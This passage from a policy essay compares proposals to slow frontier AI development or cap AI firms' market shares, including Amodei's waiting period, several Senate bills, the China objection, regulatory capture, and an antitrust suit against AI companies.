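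Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the world's AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would quadruple in that time.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Like the bans on self-service fuel, the superintelligence ban would forbid a method to firms of every size. An inspector can see whether customers are pumping their own fuel, but deciding whether a model is superintelligent would require a definition and a test that companies could dispute.

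| Proposal | What it would restrict | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Skrmetti and Frazier's presumption | Acquisitions by dominant AI firms | Share |
| Sitaraman and Narechania's separation | Combining cloud computing with models or applications | Neither; it limits combinations |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nothing yet | Pace, if governments use the tools |
| Amodei's waiting period | Research use of a new frontier model | Pace, with some effect on shares |
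| FRONTIER Act | Models that officials block as dangerous | Pace |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models without approval | Pace |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, growth in capabilities, inputs | Pace |
| Sanders's bill | Superintelligence | Pace |

The leading bills are all pace limits because their sponsors are worried about safety. They might not produce more competitors in AI.

### Foreign competitors and lost benefits

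The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would catch up. Mobile companies in the spectrum auctions had no foreign rival who could ignore the cap and sell to the same customers. A 126-day delay is about as long as the average lag of open-weight models, and the leading open-weight model is Chinese. If Chinese developers kept up their pace while American companies waited, the delay could erase the entire American lead.

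Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and fewer advances to steal. The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how fast Chinese companies would advance without American models to learn from. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China, including export controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

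Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A law that covers only one country can therefore provide months of slowdown, but probably not years. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate with China, while Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

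Foreign competition is a weaker objection to a share limit, because if Google sold 3 million chips to other American companies, the country would have as much compute as before. The risks are that foreign buyers would get the chips, which the law could forbid, or that no American company would have enough for the largest projects.

A slowdown also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei, who supports pacing, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would add $1 trillion a year to the economy, a rule that delays this by 126 days costs about $345 billion. If the rule also cuts the chance of a $100 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, that reduction is worth $500 billion, which is more than the delay costs. A reduction of a tenth of a point is worth only $100 billion. Neither the benefit nor the change in risk is known well enough to settle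 the matter this way, but the calculation shows that a delay has to reduce the risk and not just postpone it.

### Who would gain, and who would defend the law

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning it. A rule that kept companies in their current positions would suit Anthropic. This applies Stigler's theory of regulation to AI, and some evidence supports it. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger rules.

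Amodei's November plan fits the theory less well. It would let states adopt stricter laws, and it would keep companies liable for harm even if they had followed federal rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite. The waiting period would also burden the leader more than its rivals if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. The law's final wording, including who has to wait, will be better evidence of whom it serves than its supporters' motives.

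Karpf also worries that the industry might regulate itself. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate to have the government set binding standards and require independent audits. These groups could help pass a law, but if Congress later weakened it, their members would not face the loss of livelihood that small bankers feared. Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

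A share limit might have more dependable defenders. Cloud companies below a 10 percent ceiling would gain customers and cheaper chips, so they would have a strong reason to lobby to keep it. They might also lobby to exempt themselves as they grew.

### The antitrust suit

AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could be breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. To win, the subscribers must prove that there was an agreement, and publicly supporting a policy is weak evidence of one. But competitors who privately agreed to delay their products would face serious legal risk, because customers would get less than they would have under competition.

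Amodei had written days earlier that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The suit strengthens the case for legislation. A company that slows down alone loses customers, and companies that slow down together risk being sued. A law that slows them all avoids both problems. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for a law, even if it would limit competition.

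Congress could instead exempt safety agreements between AI companies from antitrust law. The old exemption for minimum retail prices is a reason for caution, because it also raised chains' profits. An AI exemption would be safer if it covered only specific measures, such as a common waiting period, and if officials had to approve each agreement.

### Whether the precedents transfer at all

Compass Lexecon's *AI* (2026), an economic consultancy's article about a discussion among competition specialists, warns that regulators cannot simply apply lessons from earlier industries to AI. The supply of chips is concentrated, but many markets for AI software are so new that their boundaries are hard to define. Some markets end up with one or two firms because that is the cheapest way to serve customers. Early rules could also handicap the company that would have won on merit.

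Narechania and Sitaraman disagree, arguing that although models change quickly, the layers of the industry and the companies that dominate the lower layers have been fairly stable. They add that waiting gives those companies time to gain political influence, which makes later rules weaker or less likely.

Earlier laws are a better guide to limiting chips than to limiting models. Chips are physical goods with known sellers, and their ownership is easier to measure than the sizes of most of the farms and shops those laws covered, so a ceiling or tax on compute has reasonable precedents. The market for models has no such stable unit, since a world-leading model can have a free equivalent a few months later. No law on stores, farms or banks had to deal with anything similar, so the precedents provide little evidence about whether a limit on models would reduce concentration.

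Compass Lexecon recommends studying these markets before acting. That is sensible for a slow-moving industry, but the AI industry could look very different by the end of a long study.
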